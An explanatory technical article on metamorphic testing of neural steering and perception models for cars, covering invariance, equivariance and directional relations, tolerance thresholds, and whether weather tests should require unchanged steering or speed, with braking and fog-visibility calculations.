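# Invariance, Equivariance and Tolerance Thresholds in Metamorphic Tests of Driving Perception

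## Testing a driving model without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody can easily supply the correct output. The tester runs a program on one input, changes that input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as a correct program's outputs would be. Since about 2017, researchers have applied the method to perception and steering software in cars. For example, they add artificial fog to a photograph of a road and expect the steering to stay roughly the same. If they mirror the photograph, a left turn should become a right turn. In both cases, the tester has to decide how the output should respond to the change and how large a deviation from that counts as a failure.

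### Why nobody can write down the correct angle

An ordinary software test pairs an input with an expected output. A test oracle is any means of telling whether an output is right, and the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one would take too many resources. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) counts autonomous systems among the hard cases because it can be very difficult to decide whether such a system's behavior meets its requirements.

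Two drivers, for example, could steer differently through the same gentle bend on a dry, empty road, one holding the middle of the lane and the other cutting a little to the inside, and both get round safely. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), whose tool DeepTest was among the first to apply metamorphic testing to steering, observe that a camera image usually has no single correct steering angle, since a car can tolerate small variations. They argue that writing a full specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

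The frame also leaves out things the driver knows. At a junction, the correct steering angle depends on where the car is going. For their Stanford student project, *End-to-end Driving Controls Predictions from Images*, Heyse and Bouton (2016) removed from their data every stretch in which the car turned onto a different road, because no model could predict those turns without knowing the driver's intention.

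Recordings of human drivers help somewhat, because they give the steering angle a person used in each frame. But that angle is only one of a range of acceptable answers, and it exists only for scenes that somebody drove. If the drive was recorded in clear weather, there is no recorded angle for the same moment in fog. Driving the road again on a foggy day would produce a different picture, with other traffic and the car in a slightly different place in its lane.

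### Building the next test from the last one

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They objected that testers valued tests that exposed errors but usually did nothing more with tests that passed, even though a passing test still carries information. They suggested using it to construct the next test.

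One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can readily confirm that the answer is the shortest. If every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints and compare the results. Another example is a program that solves simultaneous linear equations, where swapping two equations cannot change the solution. Their deliberately faulty program solved three equations correctly but reported no solution after they swapped the second and third. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have exposed the fault, because that answer was correct.

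A simpler illustration, which the 1998 report does not contain, uses the sine function. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, introduce their tests of steering in snow and rain with it. The sine repeats itself every 2π, so for any x

$$\sin(x + 2\pi) = \sin(x).$$

Suppose a program that computes sines returns 0.909 for x = 2 and 0.871 for x = 2 + 2π. Because sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), a tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing the sine of 2. The equation is a metamorphic relation, a statement of how a correct system's outputs on two or more related inputs must be related. The testing literature calls the original input, 2, the source test case and the changed input, 2 + 2π, the follow-up test case. In a steering test, the original input is a camera image or a sequence of images, and the tester makes the changed input by applying a known transformation to it.

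A metamorphic relation usually links two inputs, but it can link more. *PSALM* (2025) includes a relation for the sine function that takes five runs of the program to check. *PSALM* also notes that metamorphic testing works even when an oracle exists. This matters for driving because the original images often come with a human driver's steering angle, but the changed images do not.

### Steering models and the Udacity challenge

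A steering model is a neural network that maps camera images directly to a steering angle. Conventional systems instead use separate modules to detect objects, locate the car, plan a path and control the vehicle. According to *SSIL* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023), steering models are usually trained by imitation learning. The network receives recorded frames and the commands that a human driver gave at the time, and training adjusts it until its predictions are close to those commands. NVIDIA's DAVE-2, released in 2016, was trained this way to predict steering angles from one forward-facing camera.

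Most of the well-known steering tests use networks from a single competition. The online education company Udacity began an open-source self-driving car project in 2016 and ran a series of public challenges. *Deep Steering* (2017) records that the second challenge asked entrants to predict steering angles from visual input. Udacity collected driving data in California with a Lincoln MKZ saloon. Three cameras at the front of the car took 20 frames a second while the car logged its steering wheel position.

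Tian and her co-authors tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth. Zhang's group tested Chauffeur again, as well as Autumn and Rwightman. The entries differ in what they treat as an input. Epoch processes one image at a time. Rambo uses the differences among three consecutive frames, and Autumn uses optical flow, the apparent motion of the scene from one frame to the next. Chauffeur extracts features from each frame and predicts the steering angle from those of the last 100 frames. "Changing the input" can therefore mean altering one frame or a whole stretch of video, and a network with a memory may well react differently to the two.

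These networks are small and old by current standards. Epoch has 2,500 neurons by Tian's count, and the largest of Rambo's three parts has 13,473. Researchers still use them, partly because anyone can download them. In November 2025, *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, by Liu, Luu and colleagues, tested Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn with 75 new relations and 5,615 Udacity images.

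Other researchers had by then moved on to testing larger systems, and Liu's group reviews several of these studies. Some have tested obstacle detection in Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving system, by altering lidar data (distance measurements made with a laser) and comparing the objects the software detects before and after the change. Others have tested whether Autoware, a complete driving system, keeps a safe distance, or whether planning software makes good decisions when interacting with other road users. A few have begun using large language models to write the relations. The Udacity results are still the best for studying how a relation and its tolerance work, because the output is a single number, but they are weak evidence about any car on the road today.

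### Which angle, and in what unit

"Steering angle" can mean either the road-wheel angle, which is how far the front tyres point away from straight ahead, or the steering-wheel angle, which is how far the driver has turned the wheel. The steering-wheel angle is many times larger, by a factor called the steering ratio. For the Lincoln MKZ, ROS's *dbw_mkz_can*, a software package for controlling the car electronically, has a default ratio of 14.8, and Auburn University's *run car model description* lists the same value. Turning the steering wheel by 15 degrees therefore turns the tyres by about one degree. The conversion is approximate because, according to Autoware's *vehicle status steering status*, the ratio is not constant on some vehicles.

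The Udacity recordings contain steering-wheel angles, which the car's control software reports in radians, according to the message format in ROS's *SteeringReport*. One radian is about 57 degrees. Tian and her co-authors instead describe the angle as that of the front wheels, which turn at most 25 degrees to either side, and say that dividing it by 25 puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the discrepancy matters when measuring errors.

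Researchers usually report a steering model's error as a mean squared error. For each of n images they take the difference between the angle that the human driver used, $\hat{\theta}_i$, and the angle that the model predicts, $\theta_i$. They square the differences and average them:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)^2$$

Squaring the errors stops those to the left from cancelling those to the right, but it means taking the square root of the result to get back to an angle. Tian's group lists a mean squared error of 0.06 for Chauffeur, and Heyse and Bouton's best network scored almost exactly the same on its test images. The square root of 0.06 is about 0.245. If the unit is a radian at the steering wheel, that is 14 degrees at the wheel and a little under one degree at the tyres. If the unit is 25 degrees at the tyres, it is about six degrees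 there.

Simple geometry shows how different those are. Park and colleagues relate the road-wheel angle δ to the radius r of the circle on which the car travels by

$$\sin\delta = \frac{l}{r},$$

where l is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, which is 2.85 metres on this car. Starting from straight ahead, a tyre angle of just under one degree puts the car on a circle with a radius of about 170 metres, a gentle bend. Six degrees gives a radius of about 27 metres, which is closer to turning a street corner. A tolerance of "0.1" or "5 degrees" means little until the reader knows which wheel it refers to.

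An average can also hide a large error on a single frame. Suppose one model's steering wheel angle is off by 0.24 radians on each of ten frames, while another's is off by 0.1 radians on nine frames and by 0.7 radians, or 40 degrees, on the tenth. Both models have a mean squared error of about 0.058, but on a real road the second model's tenth frame could matter more than its other nine.

### What a violation tells the tester

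Suppose a tester requires that fog change the steering-wheel angle by no more than 2 degrees. The model predicts 10 degrees on the clear image and 25 on the foggy one, which violates this relation. If the relation is sound, at least one of the outputs is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. The fog may have hidden the lane markings and misled the network. Or the road may bend so sharply that 25 degrees was right and the network misjudged the clear image. Both outputs could also be wrong, for example if a good driver would have chosen 18 degrees.

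Adigun and colleagues make the same point with an online shop. A search restricted to one region should never return more products than the unrestricted search. If it does, there is an error, but the tester may not know where it came from. A steering test also has the human driver's recorded angle, which can sometimes show that the output on the original image was the wrong one. The angle is less useful for the changed image, where it is at best a guess at what the driver would have done.

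The test can also raise a false alarm, which is a reported violation where the system's behaviour was acceptable. In the fog example, a shift of 3 degrees at the steering wheel would break the rule, but it moves the tyres by only a fifth of a degree, and both angles might keep the car comfortably in its lane. Tian and her co-authors found a different kind of false alarm with rotated images. After a 30-degree rotation, the correct steering angle depends on what the picture now contains, so a large change in the model's output may not be a fault.

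A missed fault is the opposite case, in which the model behaves unacceptably but still satisfies the relation, so the test passes. A network that predicted a steering angle of zero for every image would pass every test that requires the steering to stay the same, but it would drive off the road at the first bend. Less extreme faults are more worrying in practice. For example, a model that steers 10 degrees too far to the left in both clear weather and fog also passes.

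Tightening the tolerance catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested the Chauffeur model on the same road images with different thresholds on their measure of departure. On average, it violated the relations in 37.8% of cases at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2. These percentages alone do not show how many of the violations that disappeared were real faults rather than false alarms.

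## Invariance, equivariance and directional relations defined

A threshold limits how far an output may stray from what a relation requires, so the tester first needs an exact statement of the requirement. Zhang and colleagues give a general one that fits both the fog test and the mirror test. With f for the correct function and x for any original input, it is

$$f(T_{\text{in}}(x)) = T_{\text{out}}(f(x)).$$

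Here $T_{\text{in}}$ is the change the tester makes to the input, and $T_{\text{out}}$ is the change that should result in the output. The left side applies f to the changed input, while the right side applies f to the original input and then changes the result. The relation holds if the two sides are equal for every x.

If $T_{\text{out}}$ leaves the output unchanged, the equation is an invariance relation. An example is sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), where $T_{\text{in}}$ adds 2π and the sine stays the same. If $T_{\text{out}}$ changes the output, the equation is an equivariance relation. Zhang's group gives the example sin(−x) = −sin(x), where both $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ reverse the sign. In a steering test, adding fog should not change the steering angle, so $T_{\text{out}}$ leaves it unchanged. Mirroring the image should change an angle of 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right, so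 $T_{\text{out}}$ reverses the sign.

Strictly speaking, invariance is a special case of equivariance, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018) define it that way in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Their example of equivariance is a program that lowers the resolution of a picture. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees before running the program gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. *Improving Equivariance in State-of-the-Art Supervised Depth and Normal Predictors* (2023) uses the stricter mathematical definition, in which the transformations form a group, so every transformation has an inverse that undoes it. Mirroring a picture a second time restores the original. Adding fog has no inverse because it wipes out detail, but metamorphic testing does not require one.

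Zhang and colleagues use the same notation for the sine function and for steering, but the two equations are justified differently. For the sine, they distinguish the mathematical function from the program that is supposed to compute it. The equation is known to be true of the function, and the tester checks whether the program satisfies it. For steering in different weather, they write the equation directly about the neural network, because nobody has the correct steering function. The belief that good steering stays the same in rain has to come from what people know about driving.

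### Relations that fix only a direction

With an equation, the tester can calculate the expected new output from the original one. Sometimes, though, the tester knows only which way the output should move. In a 2018 review of the field, Chen and colleagues note that a metamorphic relation need not be an equation, but it must involve more than one input. A program that returns 1.3 for a sine is wrong, for example, but it has broken a rule about a single input, not a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024), which deals with tax-preparation programs, also lets the tester compare numbers with any of <, ≤, =, ≥ and >.

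A directional relation is an inequality between two outputs. If v(x) is the speed that a driving system chooses for the scene x, the tester can require either

$$v(T_{\text{in}}(x)) \le v(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad v(T_{\text{in}}(x)) < v(x).$$

The choice of sign matters a good deal, because a system that ignores the change altogether satisfies ≤ and violates <.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the weaker kind to test programs that classify text as positive or negative. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not raise the tweet's positivity score s. They counted a failure only if s rose by more than 0.1, so the relation, including this output tolerance, was s($T_{\text{in}}$(x)) ≤ s(x) + 0.1. Google's commercial service failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase, while Microsoft's failed 0.8%. A program whose score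 did not change would have passed. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, used the stronger kind for a simulated car, whose speed must drop when, for example, the weather changes from sunny to rainy.

### One image, several outputs

A steering model has a single output, so the tester needs only one $T_{\text{out}}$. For each object it finds, an object detector reports a class, such as "pedestrian", and the position and size of a box around the object. The same change to the image can affect these outputs differently.

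In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) list performance, robustness, reusability and interpretability as the main kinds of requirement for machine-learned perception, and divide robustness into invariant and equivariant requirements. Invariant requirements cover changes that people cannot see, along with visible changes that preserve the picture's structure, such as moderate noise. Equivariant requirements cover changes of location or size and other visible changes of structure. To state a robustness requirement in full, the tester names a transformation and an input range, and says whether each output is invariant or equivariant over that range.

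Their main example is an object that the tester moves within the image. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in an image 640 pixels wide. The box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and its top left corner is 400 pixels from the left edge and 200 from the top. The tester moves the pedestrian 60 pixels to the right. The corner of the box should now be 460 pixels from the left edge, but the box should still measure 40 by 100 and the class should still be "pedestrian". With (a, b) for the corner, w for the width and h for the height, the requirement is

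$$T_{\text{out}}(\text{class}, a, b, w, h) = (\text{class}, a + 60, b, w, h).$$

Position is equivariant, while class and size are invariant. Hu and colleagues add that the detector should find exactly the same objects after the move as it did before.

The input range in this example is limited to rightward shifts of at most 200 pixels. The right edge of the box starts 440 pixels from the left edge of the image, so a larger shift pushes part of the pedestrian out of the picture. The box then has to shrink, and a correct detector would violate the requirement that the box stay the same size.

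Without an input range, a rule that sounds reasonable can lead to absurd requirements. Suppose that darkening any image by 1% must leave the steering angle exactly the same. If a tester darkens an image by 1% 500 times in a row, it has less than 1% of its original brightness, yet the rule still requires the original angle. Measuring the range from the original photograph, instead of applying the rule afresh to each darker copy, prevents this. *Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) handles such limits with an "applicability condition", which the inputs must meet before the relation applies to the outputs.

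Hu's group takes human perception as its standard. If people cannot see a change, their judgement cannot depend on it, so invariance follows. Each type of visible change needs its own argument for invariance. Fog, rain and snow are visible, so the taxonomy does not settle whether steering should stay the same in them. It also does not cover directional relations, because it deals with what a system perceives rather than what it does next.

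The researchers tested an invariance requirement on YOLO v4, an object detector, using one street photograph. They added random noise with a variance of 0.001. By their measure, people would not notice noise with a variance of up to 0.067. With the noise added, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the clean photograph. Both changes violate the requirement, even though finding the car corrected an error in the original output.

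### Why passing is not enough

Chen and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the algorithm that a program is meant to carry out, meaning a condition that follows logically from the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues say that if the program is correct on all the inputs concerned, then the relation holds among its outputs. A violation therefore proves that at least one output is wrong. Wrong outputs can still satisfy the relation, so a test can miss faults.

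Steering relations fit this definition badly, because nobody can deduce from an algorithm how rain should affect a steering angle. Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, accept relations that express what users expect, which seems to describe the steering tests better. But a violation of such a relation shows only that the system departed from somebody's expectation, which may be mistaken.

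Exact equality, at any rate, is not a necessary property of good steering, since several angles may be safe on the same bend. *DeepTest* (2017) relaxed the equation to avoid false alarms, and Zhang's group followed. With an output tolerance ε, the requirement becomes

$$\left| f(T_{\text{in}}(x)) - T_{\text{out}}(f(x)) \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

A network that predicts the same angle c for every image passes every invariance test, even with ε set to zero. An exact mirror test requires c = −c, so it rules out every constant except zero.

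| Requirement | Formula | Does a constant output c pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | f($T_{\text{in}}$(x)) = f(x) | Always |
| Reverse the sign | f($T_{\text{in}}$(x)) = −f(x) | Only if c = 0 |
| Do not rise | f($T_{\text{in}}$(x)) ≤ f(x) | Always |
| Fall | f($T_{\text{in}}$(x)) < f(x) | Never |

A faulty model can pass both tests without being this crude. If a model steers well and satisfies both the fog relation and the mirror relation, reversing the sign of all its outputs produces a model that turns left on every right-hand bend. The new model still passes both tests, because reversing the sign of both sides of an equation leaves it true.

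Something close to the constant-output case has occurred in practice. Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, a student project at the Technical University of Munich, warn that a classifier that gives every input the same answer would score 100% on metamorphic tests. They also trained networks on a thousandth of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and one of these networks passed all of its metamorphic tests. The right class was among its top five guesses only 6% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. It may well have been giving nearly the same answer for every image.

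They advise reporting accuracy next to the metamorphic score. *TestifAI* (2026) combines the two by counting the share of labelled inputs that a classifier still gets right after the change, so a stable but wrong answer does not count. A steering tester could similarly apply $T_{\text{out}}$ to the human driver's recorded angle and compare the result with the model's output on the changed image. A model that always output zero would then fail on any real bend. However, the tester has to assume that the driver would have responded to the change exactly as the relation requires.

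Using several different relations also helps. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six dissimilar relations exposed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could find. They caution that even a complete set of relations might not be equivalent to an oracle. Those programs had right answers to compare against, so it is hard to know how far the 90% figure applies to steering.

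### What else could explain a violation

When a steering model violates a relation, the model is at fault only if the relation holds for driving and the changed image fairly represents the intended driving condition. Running the model shows whether it satisfies the relation, but not whether either of these assumptions is true.

Whether a relation is true depends on the task, so the tester can consider this before running any tests. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) does this when grading relations that ChatGPT proposed, giving a relation zero for correctness if it conflicts with the system's specification. Testers can make mistakes even with simple arithmetic. In *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), one relation held for a subtraction function on almost all the test data but not when both numbers were zero. This exception is a limit of the relation and is not evidence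 of a bug in the function.

Some cases in driving are less clear-cut. Yousefizadeh's group adopted a relation from earlier research on a car trying to avoid an obstacle. It requires the car's steering to stay the same when the tester changes the car's position, which they note can mean starting the car in a different lane. They checked that each original scene contained an obstacle to avoid, but a car that starts in the lane next to the obstacle may have no reason to swerve. The relation would then be wrong to require the same steering.

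Conversely, perception models fairly often fail relations that are sound. *Improving Equivariance* examines networks that estimate the distance to each point in a picture. Two crops of one photograph should give matching estimates where they overlap, after an adjustment for scale, but with several leading networks they did not. Edges that were sharp in one crop were blurred in the other, and an object on a stand disappeared.

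The remaining doubt is whether the changed image is realistic. Zhang and colleagues said that DeepTest's fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled smoke, and that its rain was a set of lines drawn over the scene, without the blur that a wet camera produces. If a model steers badly on such an image, they argued, it is hard to tell whether the model or the test is at fault. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, on YouTube videos of snow and heavy rain. The results look much more convincing, but the researchers judged them by eye. They had also removed every video frame that showed a windscreen wiper, so the training images of rain lacked the wipers that drivers see constantly in heavy rain.

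In an experiment on face recognition, Zhu and colleagues treated the validity of the changed images as a separate research question. They used software to edit 200 portraits in 13 ways, for example by adding glasses or a beard, and ran four recognition programs on the 2,600 results. For comparison, they ran the same programs on 2,600 real photographs of people in varied poses and lighting. Their relation required a similarity score of at least 80% between each portrait and its edited version. One edit made women look like men. If a program no longer recognises the person after this edit, the editing software may have distorted the face, the program may be poor, or it may be unreasonable to expect recognition.

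The simplest safeguard is to make these checks in order and record each result. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) proposes this for neural networks that help run electricity grids. The tester first checks which relations apply to a given case, then generates valid variants of it, and only then looks at the largest discrepancy in the outputs, alongside the network's accuracy. Cases that fail the earlier checks stay in the record. Physical laws help a grid engineer decide whether a variant is valid, but for a foggy version of a sunny road, the tester has to judge what the fog would have hidden and how a good driver would have responded.

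## The objection that good drivers behave differently in heavy rain

A careful driver slows down in heavy rain on a motorway and leaves a longer gap to the car in front. A test that requires the same behaviour in rain as in sunshine would report both changes as faults. More realistic images of rain would not solve this problem, because the more convincing the rain looks, the more reason there is to slow down.

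In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The relation requires a system to behave in rain or fog as it does in clear weather.
2. A careful driver behaves differently in rain or fog.
3. A correctly behaving system does what a careful driver would do.
4. So a correctly behaving system violates the relation.

A metamorphic relation is a false requirement if a correctly behaving system would violate it. A test that requires a car to keep the same speed in heavy rain would raise a false alarm when a careful system slows down. More seriously, it would pass a system that ignores the rain, and so favour the dangerous system over the careful one.

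The objection works only if "behave" means the same thing for the driver and for the metamorphic relation being tested. If careful drivers change only their speed in heavy rain, their behavior is not evidence against a relation about steering.

### What the weather tests ask for

Tian and colleagues write that the steering angle should not change significantly "under any lighting/weather conditions". The same sentence restricts geometric changes, such as rotation, to small ones but sets no limit on the weather. When a simple change to the image moved a model's average error too far, they left it out of their count of faults, because the correct angle might have changed too. They exempted rain and fog from this check on the grounds that these "should produce same outputs as original images".

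Zhang and colleagues word their requirement more broadly. They count both steering and braking decisions as driving behaviours, and they expect these to stay consistent in all weather, including what they call extreme conditions, such as heavy snow and hard rain. Read literally, this requires a car to brake no earlier in a snowstorm than on a sunny day. They probably did not mean that, since their experiments measured only steering angles and they justify the requirement by saying that the scene should not much affect the angle. Their tolerance allows for small differences between safe angles, but they do not consider that a driver might have a good reason to act differently in bad weather.

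Neither group tested speed or braking, but Tian's group writes that its techniques "should be readily applicable" to braking and acceleration in models that support them. This is true of the software, which can alter images and compare any outputs. Whether braking and acceleration should also be required to stay the same in rain and fog depends on how those conditions affect a safe speed.

### What careful drivers do

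Official advice supports the claim that drivers should behave differently, and it often includes the reason. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) cites a German rule that people should drive more slowly at night because they cannot see as far ahead and have less time to stop for a hazard. Fog also reduces how far drivers can see.

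Rain also reduces grip, and the UK's Highway Code warns that stopping distances in wet weather are at least double those on dry roads. France lowers its usual motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h when it rains. UN Regulation No. 157 similarly requires automated lane-keeping systems to adapt their speed to conditions such as bad weather.

These rules describe what drivers ought to do, and a metamorphic relation is supposed to describe correct behaviour, so the objection holds even though many people no doubt drive too fast in the rain. A test based on the average driver's speed in a downpour could require driving too fast.

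Careful human driving is an imperfect guide to how an automated car should behave, because the car senses the road differently. Radar works better in fog than a camera or the human eye, so a car with radar might be right to slow down less than a human driver would, while a car with a poor camera might need to slow down more. But better sensors don't improve tyre grip, so an automated car still needs a longer braking distance on a wet road, as a human-driven car does.

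### Speed has to change

Suppose a car brakes as hard as the road allows. Friction limits its deceleration to μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road and g is 9.81 m/s². From a speed v, the car therefore stops in a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

Take μ to be 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, though real values vary with the tyres, the surface and the depth of the water. From 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, the car needs 45.5 metres to stop in the dry and 79.6 metres in the wet. To stop within 45.5 metres on the wet road, it can travel at no more than

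$$25 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.7}} \approx 18.9 \text{ m/s},$$

which is about 68 km/h. If it keeps to 25 m/s, it will still be doing 59 km/h at the point where it would have come to a halt on the dry road.

A delay before braking slightly weakens this result, because the distance the car covers during the delay does not depend on grip. With a one-second delay, the car needs 70.5 metres to stop on the dry road, and it can stop in the same distance on the wet road from 19.9 m/s.

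Fog leaves the grip alone but shortens the view. A driver who can see D metres ahead should be able to stop within D metres, which with a reaction time t means

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \le D.$$

With t again one second, the highest speeds that satisfy this are:

| Distance the driver can see | Dry road (μ = 0.7) | Wet road (μ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 30.8 m/s | 24.4 m/s |
| 50 m | 20.2 m/s | 16.3 m/s |
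| 30 m | 14.6 m/s | 11.9 m/s |

By this criterion, a driver doing 25 m/s on a dry road need not slow down when fog cuts visibility to 100 metres, but must at 50 metres. A relation that requires the speed to stay the same therefore holds in the thinner fog but not in the thicker fog.

Widening the output tolerance is a poor remedy. To accept the drop from 25 to 18.9 m/s, the tester has to allow a difference of 6.1 m/s. If the tolerance is the same in both directions, a car that speeds up to 31.1 m/s (about 112 km/h) in the rain also passes. The objection therefore holds for speed, and testers should not extend the requirement that outputs stay the same from steering to braking and acceleration.

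### Steering hardly changes

Steering depends mainly on the shape of the road, which rain does not alter. It also depends a little on speed. The formula from Park and colleagues that relates the angle of the front tyres to the radius of the bend describes a car moving slowly. At higher speeds, most cars understeer, which means that the driver has to turn the wheel further to follow the same bend. For small angles, the road-wheel angle is approximately

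$$\delta = \frac{l}{r} + K\,\frac{v^2}{gr},$$

where l and r are the wheelbase and the radius, as before, and K measures how strongly the car understeers. The fraction $v^2/(gr)$ is the sideways acceleration as a multiple of g.

For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, and with K equal to 2 degrees per g, the first term is 1.60 degrees at any speed. The second term adds 0.82 degrees at 20 m/s, for a total of 2.42, but only 0.46 degrees at 15 m/s, for a total of 2.06. A driver who slows from 20 to 15 m/s because of the rain therefore needs about 0.4 degrees less steering angle at the tyres on this bend, but the same angle on a straight road.

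An exact invariance relation for steering is therefore still false, but only slightly. Deng and colleagues allowed a difference of 1.39 degrees at the tyres when they tested for unchanged steering, and the slower driver's change in steering would be well within that tolerance. With the Lincoln's steering ratio of 14.8, the driver's change is about 5 degrees at the steering wheel. It would exceed a tolerance of 2 degrees there, even though the driver had done nothing wrong.

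The tester can also reply that adding rain to recorded images does not change the speed of the car that filmed them. Successive frames remain the same distance apart along the road, so networks that compare several frames, such as Rambo and Autumn, still receive images of a car moving at its original speed. The test therefore concerns how to steer a car already travelling at 20 m/s in the rain. The speed is the same in both versions, so the understeer term and, as long as the tyres grip, the steering angle are the same too.

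In heavy rain, the tires sometimes cannot grip well enough to follow the bend. Taking a bend of 100 m radius at 20 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of 0.41 g, which a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 cannot provide, so the car slides wide whatever the steering angle. A model that predicts the same angle as on the dry road still passes the test, because a test of steering alone cannot detect that the car entered the bend too fast.

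A driver may also choose a different path in bad weather, to avoid standing water or follow other cars' tracks in the snow. This can easily change the steering angle by more than a fraction of a degree. If the changed image contains a large puddle that the original did not, the tester has no good reason to require the original angle.

There is some evidence that good steering rarely differs in rain in the published tests. At one tolerance setting, Tian and colleagues reported 741 violations in rain and 4,448 in fog. They then checked the reported faults by eye and judged the model's output safe in 23 of the rain cases and 34 of the fog cases. If good steering often differed in rain, they should have found more false alarms. However, they were assessing their own tool, and they describe the check as subjective and approximate.

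Restricting the relation to steering therefore answers most of the objection. Deng's group in effect adopted this division, since its tests require speed to fall when day turns to night and steering to stay the same when the weather turns rainy. However, the steering test does not check how fast the car drives, which is the decision that matters most in bad weather, so a car that steers perfectly but enters thick fog at full speed passes.

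### Asking for sameness only in light rain

The tester can also keep the relation for speed but limit its inputs to mild weather. In the braking formula, the safe speed varies with the square root of friction, so a 10% loss of friction lowers the safe speed by only about 5%, from 25 m/s to 23.7 m/s. With a tolerance of 6%, the relation would be defensible for any rain that reduces dry-road friction by less than 10%.

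It is hard to know which images fall within that range. Neither the artificial rain of Tian's group nor the generated storms of Zhang's group comes with a coefficient of friction for the road. A tester can control how many streaks of rain cross the picture and still not know how slippery the road is meant to be, since a light drizzle may be falling on a road that is already soaked.

Testing in a simulator avoids some of this, because the tester can set the friction directly. Fog is easier to test even with photographs, because visibility alone determines both how the picture should look and how far ahead the driver can see. A tester who adds fog with a known visibility can use the stopping distance to decide the visibility below which the relation no longer applies. At 25 m/s with a one-second delay before braking, this limit is about 70 metres on a dry road and 105 metres on a wet one.

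Limiting the relation to drizzle and thin mist would also defeat much of the purpose of the weather tests. Zhang and colleagues generated snow and hard rain because such scenes are difficult to collect on the road. A camera is most likely to fail in those conditions.

### The same scene, a different action

A more ambitious reply is to require the system to perceive the same scene in fog and leave it free to act differently. Fog does not move a pedestrian or change the course of a lane. If a perception component h turns the image into a description of the scene, and a planner π turns that description into an action, the relation becomes

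$$h(T_{\text{in}}(x)) = h(x),$$

with no requirement on the action π(h(x)). The planner can then slow the car down without causing a violation.

This is no use for the Udacity networks, which output only an angle. For systems that do have a separate perception component, the relation is still too strict as it stands. If the planner receives exactly the same description in fog as in clear weather, and no other sensor tells it about the fog, it has to choose the same action:

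$$h(T_{\text{in}}(x)) = h(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(h(T_{\text{in}}(x))) = \pi(h(x)).$$

So requiring the whole description to stay the same brings back the false requirement that speed stay the same. Some part of the description has to change in fog.

The physics of fog suggests which part. Fog scatters light, so the contrast of a dark object against the horizon falls with its distance d as

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d},$$

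where $C_0$ is the contrast without fog and β is larger in denser fog. Meteorologists commonly take the visibility to be the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. When the visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian 40 metres away then keeps 30% of the original contrast, and a stationary car 120 metres away keeps less than 3%.

In fog, a good perception system should still detect the pedestrian, probably with less confidence, but it may reasonably miss the distant car. If it reports the car as confidently as it did without fog, it may be guessing or using faint traces that the artificial fog left in the image and real fog would have hidden. A test that requires the same detections with the same confidence rewards this behavior.

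The tester can instead set a separate requirement for each part of the description:

| Output of the perception component | What should happen when the tester adds thick fog |
|---|---|
| Class and position of an object that is still visible | Stay the same |
| Confidence in that object | Not rise |
| Distance to which the system can see | Fall |
| Road beyond that distance | Change from "clear" to "unknown" |

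The last two rows matter most for the car's speed. In the table of safe speeds, a planner whose input shows 100 metres of clear, dry road can drive at 30.8 m/s, while one whose input shows only 50 metres of visibility must keep to 20.2 m/s. If the system treats the road it cannot see as empty, the planner receives no signal to slow down.

It is harder to say how far the confidence should fall. One reasonable standard is that a stated confidence should mean the same in any weather. For example, about 60% of the objects that a detector reports with 60% confidence should really be there, whether in fog or sunshine. Checking this requires many images with known contents, which metamorphic testing was meant to do without. The original images can supply some of this information, because adding fog to an image does not change which objects are on the road.

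### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which may fail to detect when its visibility is reduced. FSD drives the car under the supervision of a human driver and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

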